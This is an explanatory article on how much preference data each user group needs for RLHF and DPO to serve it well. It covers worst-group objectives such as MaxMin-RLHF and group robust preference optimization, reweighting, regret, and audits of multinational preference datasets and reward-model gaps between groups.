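# Per-group data coverage targets in preference learning

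## What does it mean to cover a group in preference data?

Chatbot developers tune language models on records of which of two answers people prefer. The people who supply these records seldom resemble the chatbot's users, and some groups of users supply almost none. A per-group data coverage target is the amount of preference data each group must contribute before a developer can rely on the resulting model for that group. Few published works use the phrase "coverage target", so readers have to piece the idea together from research on robust training (training meant to work well for every group), statistical sampling, and pluralistic alignment, which studies how a model should serve people who disagree.

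Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference records for an assistant used in three countries: 94,000 from country A, 5,000 from country B and 1,000 from country C. A user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", a prompt that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses as an illustration. The model can reply by appealing to the user's faith or by offering secular comfort. If every record concerns this choice, and 70% of people in A prefer the secular reply, against 30% in B and C, then the secular reply is preferred in 67.6% of the records. A model that ignores country learns to favour it everywhere. Its predictions of people's choices are right only 30% of the time in country C, but this can't be seen from its overall accuracy of 67.6%, which is close to the 70% that a model that takes country into account could reach.

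Real preference data has been about this narrow. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had a label from only one contractor. The team found that contractors who had supplied no training data liked the model about as much as those who had, but called the experiment preliminary and left open how the model would perform for broader groups of users.

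### From a comparison to a tuned model

A preference comparison is one record of a person choosing between two answers to the same prompt. To turn a pile of comparisons into something a model can learn from, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that people tend to choose the answer with the higher one. The Bradley-Terry model makes the assumption exact. For answers A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B),

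P(a person chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that someone prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first response's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Adding 10 to both rewards does not change the probability. The formula cannot represent circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

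A reward model is a model trained on preference comparisons to score answers. It often starts as a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, which means minimising the average of −log P(the chosen answer wins) over all comparisons. Every comparison has the same weight in that average. In the three-country example, the pooled records imply a lead of 0.74 for the secular reply, whereas the preferences of B and C imply a deficit of 0.85. One score cannot express both, and the 94,000 records from A determine the result. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on personalised reward models, describes the same tendency for a reward model trained on mixed data to learn mainly the majority group's preferences.

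Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, compare this to assuming a single user who holds the average opinion. In their example, people split 51% to 49% on a question. A model that always picks the more popular answer displeases 49% of people every time, and a model that picks each answer as often as people prefer it displeases everyone about half the time. More comparisons would measure the split more precisely but improve neither outcome. Giving the reward model information about the person does help, for instance by adding the user's country to the prompt. The model can then learn a different score for country C, but that score will depend on C's 1,000 comparisons and whatever C shares with A and B.

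The scores next steer the language model itself. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy: a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The reference policy is the model as it stood before preference tuning. Tuning looks for the policy that maximises

average reward of its answers − β × (its divergence from the reference policy)

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Neither effect helps much if the reward model was never accurate for country C.

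Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization, starts from a known solution to the problem above: for a given reward r, the best policy π gives answer y to prompt x the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the reference policy and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) means summing over every possible answer, which is too expensive to do. Solving for the reward instead gives

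r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. This leaves a formula for the probability of each recorded choice that uses only the policy and the reference policy. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, and the policy also serves as the reward model. This removes a stage of training but does not change who supplied the comparisons.

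### Groups and jurisdictions

A group is a set of users that the developer defines in advance, for instance by language, age or country. The developer measures error separately for each group. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024), each group has its own set of comparisons, and the training data is the union of these sets. The same prompt may appear in several sets with different preferred responses.

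Measuring each group separately matters because errors can cancel in the average. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, construct a case with two groups of equal size. People in one group choose option A 80% of the time, and people in the other choose it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two rates still predicts the correct overall rate of 50%. Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility and make no claim about how often it happens, but it shows that an accurate average doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for any particular group.

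A jurisdiction is a territory with its own law. It can serve as a group because its residents have preferences, although people within a country disagree and many linguistic and religious communities cross borders. Unlike other groups, a jurisdiction also imposes rules. A developer can learn from preference data what residents want, but not what the law permits. If the law of country C forbids a certain kind of answer, that answer remains unlawful even if residents prefer it in a hundred thousand comparisons.

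### Three measures of coverage

Coverage has an older meaning in database research, where it is a count. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, call a group covered if the dataset holds at least a threshold number of records that match it. Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023), in *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, apply the same definition to photographs and give 50 as an example threshold. Coverage in this sense aims to include every group rather than to copy the population's proportions, an aim that *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) nicknames "Noah's Ark". If 1% of the assistant's users live in country C, a proportional dataset gives C 1% of the comparisons, which may be far too few.

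For preference data a count of comparisons is a start, and it misses two things. One is the number of distinct people behind the comparisons. Suppose the developer wants to know how often people in C prefer the shorter of two answers. The average is 50%, and individuals differ around it with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With m people who each judge n pairs, the standard error of the estimate is

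√((W/n + B) / m)

where W is the variance in one person's choices (here 0.21) and B the variance between people (here 0.04). Ten thousand comparisons from 12 people give a standard error of 5.8 points. That is no better than 75 comparisons from 75 people. If the same 12 people went on judging pairs forever, the error would stay at 5.8 points, because n shrinks only W. Ten thousand people judging one pair each would bring it down to half a point.

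Barreto and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models. Their bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the population of users contains the same two variances. With a fixed set of raters, part of the bound remains however many comparisons they make. For a fixed total of comparisons, the bound is tightest when each comparison comes from a newly drawn person. The proof assumes that raters are a random sample of the population, which contractors on a labelling platform are not, so in practice 12 people may be worse than the arithmetic implies.

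There are still reasons to work with few people. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small so that they could talk through difficult cases with contractors who did the work full-time. *The urban right to AI* (2026) reports a dataset of 42,235 comparisons between images of public space from 18 participants, about 2,350 each, collected through a platform built to be accessible to people with disabilities. The dataset has many comparisons, but 18 people are a small sample of any larger public. Sometimes nobody outside the original project can tell how the judgments are divided among annotators. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that the preference dataset HelpSteer2 comes without any record of which annotator gave which score.

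Counts also don't measure breadth, the range of topics the comparisons cover. A cooking app in country C might supply 10,000 comparisons from 4,000 people, all about recipes. The group would meet its targets for comparisons and people, but the developer would still know nothing about how its members want the assistant to discuss illness, religion or money.

Preference data needs varied answers as well as varied prompts, because people can only choose among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers to everyday prompts from each of 21 language models and checked which values the answers expressed. On average across the models, a set contained at least one answer expressing traditional values 15% of the time, and at least one expressing "survival" values (an emphasis on economic and physical security) 30% of the time. Someone in country C who wants the reply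 that appeals to faith will usually be unable to express that preference, however many pairs they judge. Asking a single model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised the figures to 60% and 53%.

Reinforcement learning theory defines coverage more exactly. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare how often a policy gives an answer with how often the source of the training answers gave it, and call the policy covered if that ratio never exceeds some constant. If the policy that suits country C would give the faith-based reply 60% of the time, and the model that wrote the candidate answers gave it 0.2% of the time, the ratio is 300. They prove that direct preference optimization is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the ratio is bounded for every possible policy. Tuning against a separate reward model with freshly sampled answers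 needs the bound only for policies close to the reference policy. So the same comparisons from C may be enough for the second method but not the first. Direct preference optimization may still do well in practice without the guarantee.

### From a tolerated error to a coverage target

A coverage target is the minimum coverage a group needs for its error to stay within a stated tolerance. Deriving the minimum from the tolerance takes several steps, and a statistician can complete only some of them. The table shows the steps for country C, where the goal is to answer the question about shorter answers correctly.

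| Step | Example for country C | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences count | Adults in C who use the assistant | Value judgment |
| What counts as an error | A wrong estimate of how often they prefer the shorter answer | Value judgment |
| How much error to accept, and at what risk of exceeding it | 5 percentage points, with a 5% risk | Value judgment |
| Which prompts and answers the data must include | Topics in proportion to use, plus rare topics where a bad answer does harm | Usage statistics for the proportions, a value judgment for the additions |
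| How much people in C differ | A standard deviation of 20 points between people | Statistics, from a pilot study |
| How much data follows | At least 62 people; 78 if each judges 20 pairs | Statistics |

The developer's existing 1,000 comparisons from C would miss this target if 50 people had judged 20 pairs each, but would meet it if 200 people had judged five each. A reward model has to rank answers to far more than one question, so its requirement is correspondingly larger.

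Halving the tolerated error takes four times as many people, because the standard error falls with the square root of their number. The same relationship holds when the error is regret, the gap between a group's result and the best result attainable for it. For learning from a fixed record of past decisions, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a sufficient number of samples that grows with one over the square of the tolerated regret, multiplied by a coverage ratio much like the one Song and colleagues use. Poor breadth therefore increases this number at every level of tolerance. If the record never contains what the best policy would do, no amount of further data of the same kind can guarantee reaching that policy.

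Asudeh and colleagues treat the threshold as an input that others must supply through statistical analysis, and mention a rule of thumb from survey research of 20 to 50 samples for each minor subgroup. A developer who adopts such a number accepts some level of error for the group without stating it. Choosing the tolerated error first and deriving the threshold from it lets people debate that choice. They will often disagree about whether every group deserves the same tolerance. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of labelers from that group might deserve more weight, which is a reason to accept less error there than elsewhere. Developers who use worst-group objectives, which train a model for whichever group fares worst, also take a position on this question.

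## Why does protecting the worst-served group take data as well as reweighting?

A developer who finds that a model serves country C badly can reweight the existing comparisons, so that some groups' comparisons count for more, or collect new ones. Reweighting is far cheaper because it doesn't require recruiting anyone. It works when the data already contains information about what people in C want but training has neglected it. If the data lacks that information, the developer has to collect new comparisons, because reweighting can't supply it.

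### The average objective and the worst-group objective

Let L_g be the average loss on group g's comparisons, where loss is the −log P that reward-model training minimises. Group g supplies N_g of the N comparisons. The two objectives are then

average objective: minimise the sum over groups of (N_g / N) × L_g

worst-group objective: minimise the largest L_g

When training minimizes the average loss, each group's influence equals its share of the data. When it minimizes the highest group loss instead, only the group with that loss has any influence, until its loss falls to the level of another group's.

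In the three-country example, countries B and C have the same preferences, so they can count as one group with 6,000 records, against 94,000 from A. In A, 70% of people prefer the secular reply, compared with 30% in B and C. Suppose the model has no information about the country and must predict the same percentage for everybody.

| What the model learns | Predicted preference for the secular reply | Loss in A | Loss in B and C | Average loss |
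|---|---|---|---|---|
| One figure, average objective | 67.6% | 0.612 | 0.906 | 0.630 |
| One figure, worst-group objective | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| A figure for each group | 70% in A, 30% in B and C | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.611 |

The average objective brings A to within 0.002 of the lowest attainable loss but leaves B and C worse off than a coin toss, which has a loss of 0.693. The worst-group objective treats everyone equally and improves the result for B and C, but its predictions are no better than a coin toss for anyone. Only the last row serves both groups well, and it requires a model that can tell them apart.

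### One reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn the failure of the single figure into a theorem. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for tuning a language model on people's preferences.) A reward model that learns from pooled comparisons ends up representing a weighted average of the groups' preferences, with each group's share of the feedback as its weight. The distance between the parameters of this pooled model and those that would suit group g is at least

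ε × (1 − s) / (4D)

where s is the group's share, D caps the size of the numerical features that describe an answer, and ε measures how far the group's preferences stand apart from the others'. With two groups and one question, ε is just the difference between their rates, here 0.4. The bound is then about 16 times as large for B and C (s = 0.06) as for A (s = 0.94). The proof lets the number of comparisons go to infinity, so a larger dataset with the same proportions would not shrink the bound. Chakraborty and colleagues then show that the tuned language model inherits the problem: its reward for a group falls short of what a policy made for that group would earn, by an amount that again grows with the group's distinctiveness and with the smallness of its share.

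The paper calls this an impossibility result, which is a little stronger than what it proves. The theorem assumes a reward model that receives only the prompt and the answer, so it doesn't apply to one that also receives the user's country.

The effect on a single reward model is still large. In a test where GPT-4 simulated users from two groups with different preferences, the reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy when the groups were the same size. Accuracy for the second group fell to 48.8% when it was outnumbered two to one, and to 42.0% at ten to one. Over the same range, accuracy for the larger group rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

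MaxMin-RLHF first learns a separate reward model for each group, without needing group labels. It starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that makes their recorded choices most probable. It then retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. In a test with 60 simulated users, every user was in the right group after the fourth round.

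Finding hidden groups in this way requires data that a developer with predefined groups doesn't need. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove for a simple linear reward that one choice among three answers per person can reveal the mix of preference types, but one two-way comparison per person cannot, however many people take part. The result for two-way comparisons conflicts with the earlier finding that a fixed number of comparisons is most useful when each comes from a new person, unless the developer records each person's group.

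In its second stage MaxMin-RLHF tunes the language model to maximise

lowest average reward of any group − β × (divergence from the reference policy)

At each step, the algorithm scores the current policy's answers with every group's reward model, finds the group with the lowest average reward, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. Chakraborty and colleagues base this on the egalitarian rule in social choice theory that a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible.

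The first MaxMin-RLHF experiment had a majority (80%) that preferred positive film reviews and a minority (20%) that preferred short ones. Tuning GPT-2 against a single reward model produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This is an easy case for the method, since one review can satisfy both groups.

A second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as judge. On one pair of groups, MaxMin-RLHF beat the untuned model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. Training with a single reward model gave win rates of 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equal in size, and 55.1% and 45.1% when the first group was ten times as large. The equal-size figures are the fair comparison, because MaxMin-RLHF also learned from an even split of users. The evaluation used only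 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of around 7 points if GPT-4 judged each prompt once.

### Group robust preference optimization, step by step

The method of Ramesh and colleagues pursues a similar aim without separate reward models. (Its abbreviation, GRPO, now usually refers to group relative policy optimization, which is something else.) It starts from direct preference optimization, adds the group to the prompt, and looks for the policy π that solves

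minimise over π, maximise over α: the sum over groups of α_g × L_g(π)

L_g(π) is the direct preference optimization loss on group g's comparisons. The weights α_g are non-negative and sum to one. For any policy, the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the formula is the worst-group objective in another form. This form lets an algorithm adjust the weights gradually while it trains the policy. Ramesh and colleagues treat this as a game between two players, one choosing the policy to lower the weighted loss and the other choosing the weights to raise it.

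Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset. Its group is g with probability N_g / N.
2. Compute the loss on this comparison under the current policy, and multiply the group's weight α_g by e^(η × loss × N / N_g), where η sets how fast the weights move.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one again.
4. Adjust the policy to reduce the loss on this comparison, with a step size proportional to α_g × N / N_g.

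The factor N / N_g corrects for group size. Country C supplies 1% of the comparisons, so the algorithm draws one of them in about 1 step out of 100, and the factor makes that step count 100 times. On average, each group's weight then grows at a rate that depends on its loss and not on how much data it has. If η is 0.01 and the losses stay at 0.9 in C and 0.6 in A, then after 1,000 steps C's weight has grown about 20 times as much as A's.

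The correction makes training less stable. A single comparison from country C multiplies C's weight by about 2.5, while one from country A multiplies A's weight by 1.006. A comparison from C has this large effect even if it records a misclick.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for well-behaved (convex) losses, such as when a developer tunes only the model's last layer, the worst group's loss approaches its minimum at a rate of one over the square root of the number of steps. These steps are passes over comparisons the developer already has, so the proof shows that the algorithm finds the best policy for that dataset, which may not be the best policy for the people of C.

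Their synthetic tests simulated two groups, with 300 comparisons in total, that differed in size, in how hard their preferences were to learn, or in both. The tests compared the robust method with ordinary training and with importance weighting, which here weighted each comparison inversely to the size of its group. Over 20 runs, the robust method gave the lowest worst-group loss in every setting. Its lead over importance weighting was smallest when only the sizes differed. When only the difficulty differed, importance weighting had no effect because it corrects only for size.

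The test on a language model used Gemma-2B and survey answers from five countries: Nigeria (572 items), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). For each survey question, the preferred answer was a country's most popular option, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. The data therefore contained no human comparisons of chatbot replies and did not record disagreement within each country. Across five runs, a squared-loss variant of the robust method lowered the worst-served country's loss, raised its accuracy, and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries.

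The method shifted weight towards the second and fifth groups, which the model already predicted worst before preference tuning. If the groups follow the order in which the paper lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of any group, so a count of comparisons would not have identified it as badly served. Ramesh and colleagues also say their method has no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

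These experiments used models that were small even when the papers appeared, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants. The mathematics, however, does not depend on model size. Ramesh and colleagues prove that if the prompt includes the group, the policy that maximises the worst group's reward (less the usual penalty for divergence) is also the optimal policy for ordinary tuning. A policy that recognises the group can answer C's prompts in C's way without changing its answers to A, so it can do the best possible for every group at once. This assumes that the rewards are known and that the policy is flexible enough to treat each group's prompts separately. Reweighting therefore helps when groups compete for a single shared score, a model's limited capacity, or a limited number of training steps. Without that competition, C's remaining error comes from not knowing C's rewards.

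### What weights can't add

Importance weighting in its general form multiplies the loss on each comparison by

(the group's share of the population) / (the group's share of the data)

Reweighting corrects the average for uneven sampling by weighting each group by the ratio of its population share to its share of the data. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) point out that the estimate becomes highly variable when this ratio is large for some group, as it is for a severely underrepresented one.

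If a developer has 100,000 comparisons, 1,000 of them from country C, and wants C to count for half, each comparison from C gets a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5. If individual comparisons vary equally in both groups, the weighted average is only as precise as an average of 3,960 comparisons collected half from C and half from elsewhere. The average for C alone has the same standard error whether each of its 1,000 comparisons counts once or fifty times, because counting a comparison again adds no information about what other people in C would prefer.

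Proposition 1 of Rolf and colleagues considers a developer who estimates a fixed model's weighted loss from a dataset of a given size. The estimate is most precise when each group's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the loss within that group, which means equal weights if all groups are equally variable. For any other weights, a different allocation of the same number of comparisons would estimate the same quantity with less variance. That allocation contains more data from any group that the developer was weighting more heavily than the inverse-proportion rule prescribes. In the example, 50,000 comparisons from C and 50,000 from elsewhere, all weighted equally, would give an estimate with a variance 25 times lower. Because the proposition concerns estimating the loss of one fixed model, it doesn't by itself settle how a model will perform after training.

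Rolf and colleagues ran experiments on five datasets: images of animals and vehicles, photographs of skin lesions from older and younger patients, book ratings in two genres, online-course results by level of education, and incomes by sex. They held the size of the training set fixed, varied each group's share from 0% to 100%, and compared ordinary training with importance weighting. On the two image datasets, they also tried group distributionally robust optimization, the worst-group method that Ramesh and colleagues built on. Both corrections helped most when one group had a very small share, and their advantage faded as the allocation improved. The worst-group method reduced group losses more than importance weighting did. Importance weighting had little effect on the course and income data, and it made the loss worse on the book ratings. They concluded that the composition of the dataset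 determined performance more consistently than reweighting did.

The size of these effects may not carry over to reward models, because none of the tasks involves preferences between answers and a reward model built on a large language model starts with far more general knowledge than the study's classifiers. When Rolf and colleagues gave the model each record's group as an input, the loss on very small groups could worsen more severely, probably because the model had few examples from which to learn what was specific to each group. This seems relevant to assistants that receive the user's country in the prompt.

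### How MaxMin-RLHF degrades with a small group

MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's reward model only from that group's comparisons, so it should be sensitive to how many there are. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) describes it as the de facto framework for fairness among groups with different preferences, then tests it with smaller and smaller minorities. The paper replicates the film-review experiment on GPT-2 and adds a task with school mathematics problems, in which the majority preferred brief correct answers and the minority preferred long, Socratic explanations. The table gives the tuned model's average score by the minority's standards. The last row gives the score for the same objective when the algorithm knows the true rewards and doesn't have to estimate them.

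| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews | Mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.239 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.137 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.194 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.296 |
| True rewards known | 0.808 | 0.415 |

For film reviews, the score declines steadily as the minority shrinks, although every row uses the same objective. The last row shows that this objective can serve the minority well. The shortfall comes from estimating the rewards, and as a remedy Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning part of the reward model from all groups together.

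They also write that MaxMin-RLHF needs a minority share of roughly 20% before it reaches some form of parity with the majority. It would be a mistake to adopt this as a coverage target. Even at 20% the film-review score is 0.135 below what known rewards would give, which is more than 60% of the shortfall at 1%. In the mathematics task the scores don't rise steadily at all: 1% does better than 5% or 10%, and a share of 15%, with a score of 0.317, does better than 20%. The preferences in both tasks came from formulas, such as 70% for positive sentiment and 30% for brevity, and not from people. (The paper's introduction describes the two groups' tastes in the film-review task differently from its experimental section, so it is also unclear how closely the replication follows the original.)

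A more basic problem is that 20% is a share, while the error bound that Mukherjee and colleagues cite for a group's reward model depends on the number of comparisons from the group. The bound shrinks with the square root of that number. On this account, a minority could be well covered by 1% of 100,000 comparisons, which is 1,000, and badly covered by 20% of 1,000, which is 200.

With a 1% minority, MaxMin-RLHF also served the majority poorly. The majority score on film reviews was 0.445, against 0.848 with known rewards, even though nearly all the data came from that group. This is plausibly because the algorithm optimises at each step for the group it estimates to be worst off, so a poor estimate leads it to favour the wrong group or the wrong answers. Mukherjee and colleagues analyse part of this problem. For their own version of the method, they derive how many comparisons, beyond those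 needed for ordinary tuning, are enough to identify the worst-served group correctly. That number grows roughly with one over the fourth power of the gap between the worst-served group and the next, so halving the gap multiplies it by about 16. It is an upper limit on what is required and could be far too high. Still, it makes sense that extra data is needed, because a developer has to know who is worst served before training can favour them.

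### Worst error or worst regret?

So far, "worst-served" has meant the group with the highest loss or the lowest reward. By either measure, the worst-served group can be one for which nothing more can be done. Suppose people in group D split 55 to 45 on a typical comparison, while people in group C agree 90% of the time.

| Group | Current loss | Lowest attainable loss | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
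| C | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.69 | 0.69 | none |

The model already predicts D's choices as well as anyone could without knowing more about the individuals. A worst-group error objective still keeps its weight on D, because D's loss stays the highest whatever the model does. A developer who collected data on the same principle would keep paying for comparisons from D without any gain, while C still needed data. It would be worth checking first whether D consists of two groups with opposite preferences, since separating them could reduce the lowest loss the model can reach on D.

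Regret avoids this. Chidambaram and colleagues measure it for each group as

(average reward of the best policy for that group) − (average reward of this policy)

with both terms scored by the group's own reward. They first train a policy for each group, then combine these into one policy that minimises the largest regret. The weights follow a multiplicative rule like the one above, with regret in place of loss. For D the regret would be close to zero, and the weight would move to C.

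Regret also solves a problem with comparing rewards directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group has the lowest reward. Unless the developer puts the groups' rewards on a common scale, the "minimum" in MaxMin-RLHF depends partly on each reward model's arbitrary zero point. The constant cancels in regret because it appears in both of the terms being subtracted.

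The drawback is that nobody observes the best attainable result. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that their first stage finds the best policy for each group, which is doubtful for a group with little data. Their calculation infers a group's rewards from how far its own policy has moved from the reference policy. If C has so few comparisons that its policy has hardly moved, the formula gives C a regret near zero under every possible policy, so the least-covered group would look like the best-served one. A floor for the loss is similarly hard to estimate. Rolf and colleagues include one for each group in their model of how loss falls with more data, and for ratings of fantasy books their fitted value was practically zero, with a standard deviation of 0.72 on a scale of one to five stars.

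Error exaggerates the needs of groups whose members disagree, and regret can hide the needs of groups we know little about. Regret is the better guide once a group has enough data to estimate what is attainable. Until then, a low estimated regret is not a reason to stop collecting data.

### The cost to everyone else

The usual objection to worst-group objectives is that they lower average quality, and in the opening example they do. Moving from the average to the worst-group objective raised the average loss from 0.630 to 0.693, with 94% of the data coming from the group that lost out. Ramesh and colleagues accept that their objective may be too conservative. Their reply is to mix the two:

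(1 − χ) × (average loss) + χ × (largest group loss)

At χ = 0 this is the average objective, and at χ = 1 it is the worst-group objective. In the example, χ = 0.25 gives a loss of 0.641 in A and 0.773 in B and C. This removes more than half of the smaller group's excess loss over the coin toss under the average objective, while the average loss rises only to 0.649. However, the response to χ isn't smooth, and any value above about 0.47 produces the coin toss for everybody. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work. The choice isn't purely technical, since it determines how much loss in A is acceptable for a given improvement in C.

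The conflict between average and worst-group performance is often milder than in an example where one figure must serve every group. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, the average loss barely changed over a wide middle range of allocations, while the losses of individual groups changed considerably. A developer could therefore move data towards the worse-served group without raising the average loss much. For images of animals and vehicles, and for skin lesions, worst-group training sometimes lowered the average loss as well when one group was scarce. Average quality fell sharply, however, when animals made up less than about 10% of their training set, or older patients less than about 20% of theirs.

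## How well are different groups covered today?

A developer has to know how much data each group has supplied before collecting more from a badly served group. Outsiders can rarely tell this for commercial assistants. One published figure is that about 40 contractors judged answers for InstructGPT. For HH, a set of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness that Anthropic released in 2022, Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, or nearly 1,500 each on average, all in English. The HH data doesn't link choices to the people who made them, so nobody can work out how many came from women, for example, or from people over 60. Both figures are four years old and may not describe current practice. But Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, still list who gives feedback among the things that reward-model developers control and often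 leave undocumented.

### Datasets that span several countries

Some public datasets record who made each choice. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a website for paid studies, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey, then held about six conversations with language models on subjects they chose. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider. PRISM has 27,172 of these rated sets, and a set of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons.

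Kirk and colleagues matched PRISM's participants in the United Kingdom and the United States to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of people. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL* that over 65% of PRISM's participants are white and over 40% come from the two census-matched countries. That leaves at most about 900 people for the other 73 countries, an average of about 12 each. In the earlier example, answering one question to within five points took at least 62 people, and at most 14 of these countries could have that many. All of PRISM's participants also speak English, which makes them an unusual minority in many countries.

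Kirk and colleagues tested how much it matters who is asked. They had samples of 100 Americans pick their favourite model, then checked how other participants had rated it. The models picked by samples of 100 white people served the population as a whole at least as well as those picked by representative samples, but served non-white participants less well.

Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset covers fewer countries than PRISM but has far more data from each. Its 3,603 annotators came from a data-labelling platform in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, about 720 per country on average. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement about a single prompt. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not education. The dataset has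 no annotators from Africa, the Middle East or East Asia. Speakers of Tamil or Bengali can appear only if they judge answers in Hindi or English.

Agarwal and colleagues covered 20 countries without asking anyone to compare answers. They took 100 respondents per country from the Integrated Values Survey, a collection of national surveys covering 92 countries. They then used language models to turn each respondent's replies into a dilemma with two answers, presumably one the person would prefer and one they wouldn't.

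| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 2,000 survey respondents |
| Countries | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| Languages | 99% English | 66% French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi; the rest English | English |
| Records | 27,172 | 233,319 | About 500,000 |
| Source of the preferences | Participants' ratings | Annotators' choices | Language models, working from survey replies |

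PLURAL's half a million records were derived from the survey responses of 2,000 people, none of whom saw the answers being compared. The records count as coverage only if the survey responses were converted into comparisons accurately. Agarwal and colleagues asked people in India, Brazil and Japan to judge models trained on the data, but Prolific didn't have enough participants to do the same in Malaysia or Zimbabwe. Some groups are underrepresented in preference data partly because the usual recruiting platforms barely reach them.

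### Gaps in finished reward models

An audit can find that a reward model serves some groups worse than others even if nobody knows who labelled its training data. Li and colleagues used nine public reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score the answers that PRISM participants had rated. They counted how often each model ranked a pair of answers in the same order as the participant. For each of nine attributes, the gap is the highest group agreement rate minus the lowest.

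| Attribute | Gap across the nine models (percentage points) | Models with a significant difference (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 |
| Marital status | 2.0 to 7.3 | 7 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 |
| Employment | 1.3 to 5.3 | 8 |

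A large gap between groups can be less trustworthy than a small one. RISE-Judge's 10.1-point gap between religious groups isn't statistically significant, while FsfairX's 4.4-point gap between age groups is. Comparing the best and worst of many groups tends to pick out chance extremes, especially when some groups are tiny. Suppose people's individual agreement rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a dataset has ten religious groups of ten people each. Even if the model served all the groups equally well, the best and worst would differ by nearly 10 points on average.

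The p-values are probably also too small. Li and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which treats every comparison as independent, but each PRISM participant supplied many of them. Participants also chose their own topics, so a model may agree less with one group because its members asked about harder or more divisive ones. I put the most weight on ethnicity and location, where the differences are moderate in size but appear in nearly every model.

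A small gap between groups doesn't prove that a model serves them well either. Li and colleagues retrained two reward models to give equal scores to answers written from different groups' perspectives. The average gap fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other, but the models' scores on standard reward-model tests also dropped by 3 to 11 points. Taken to the extreme, the method produces a model that gives every answer the same score, which removes the gap without helping any group.

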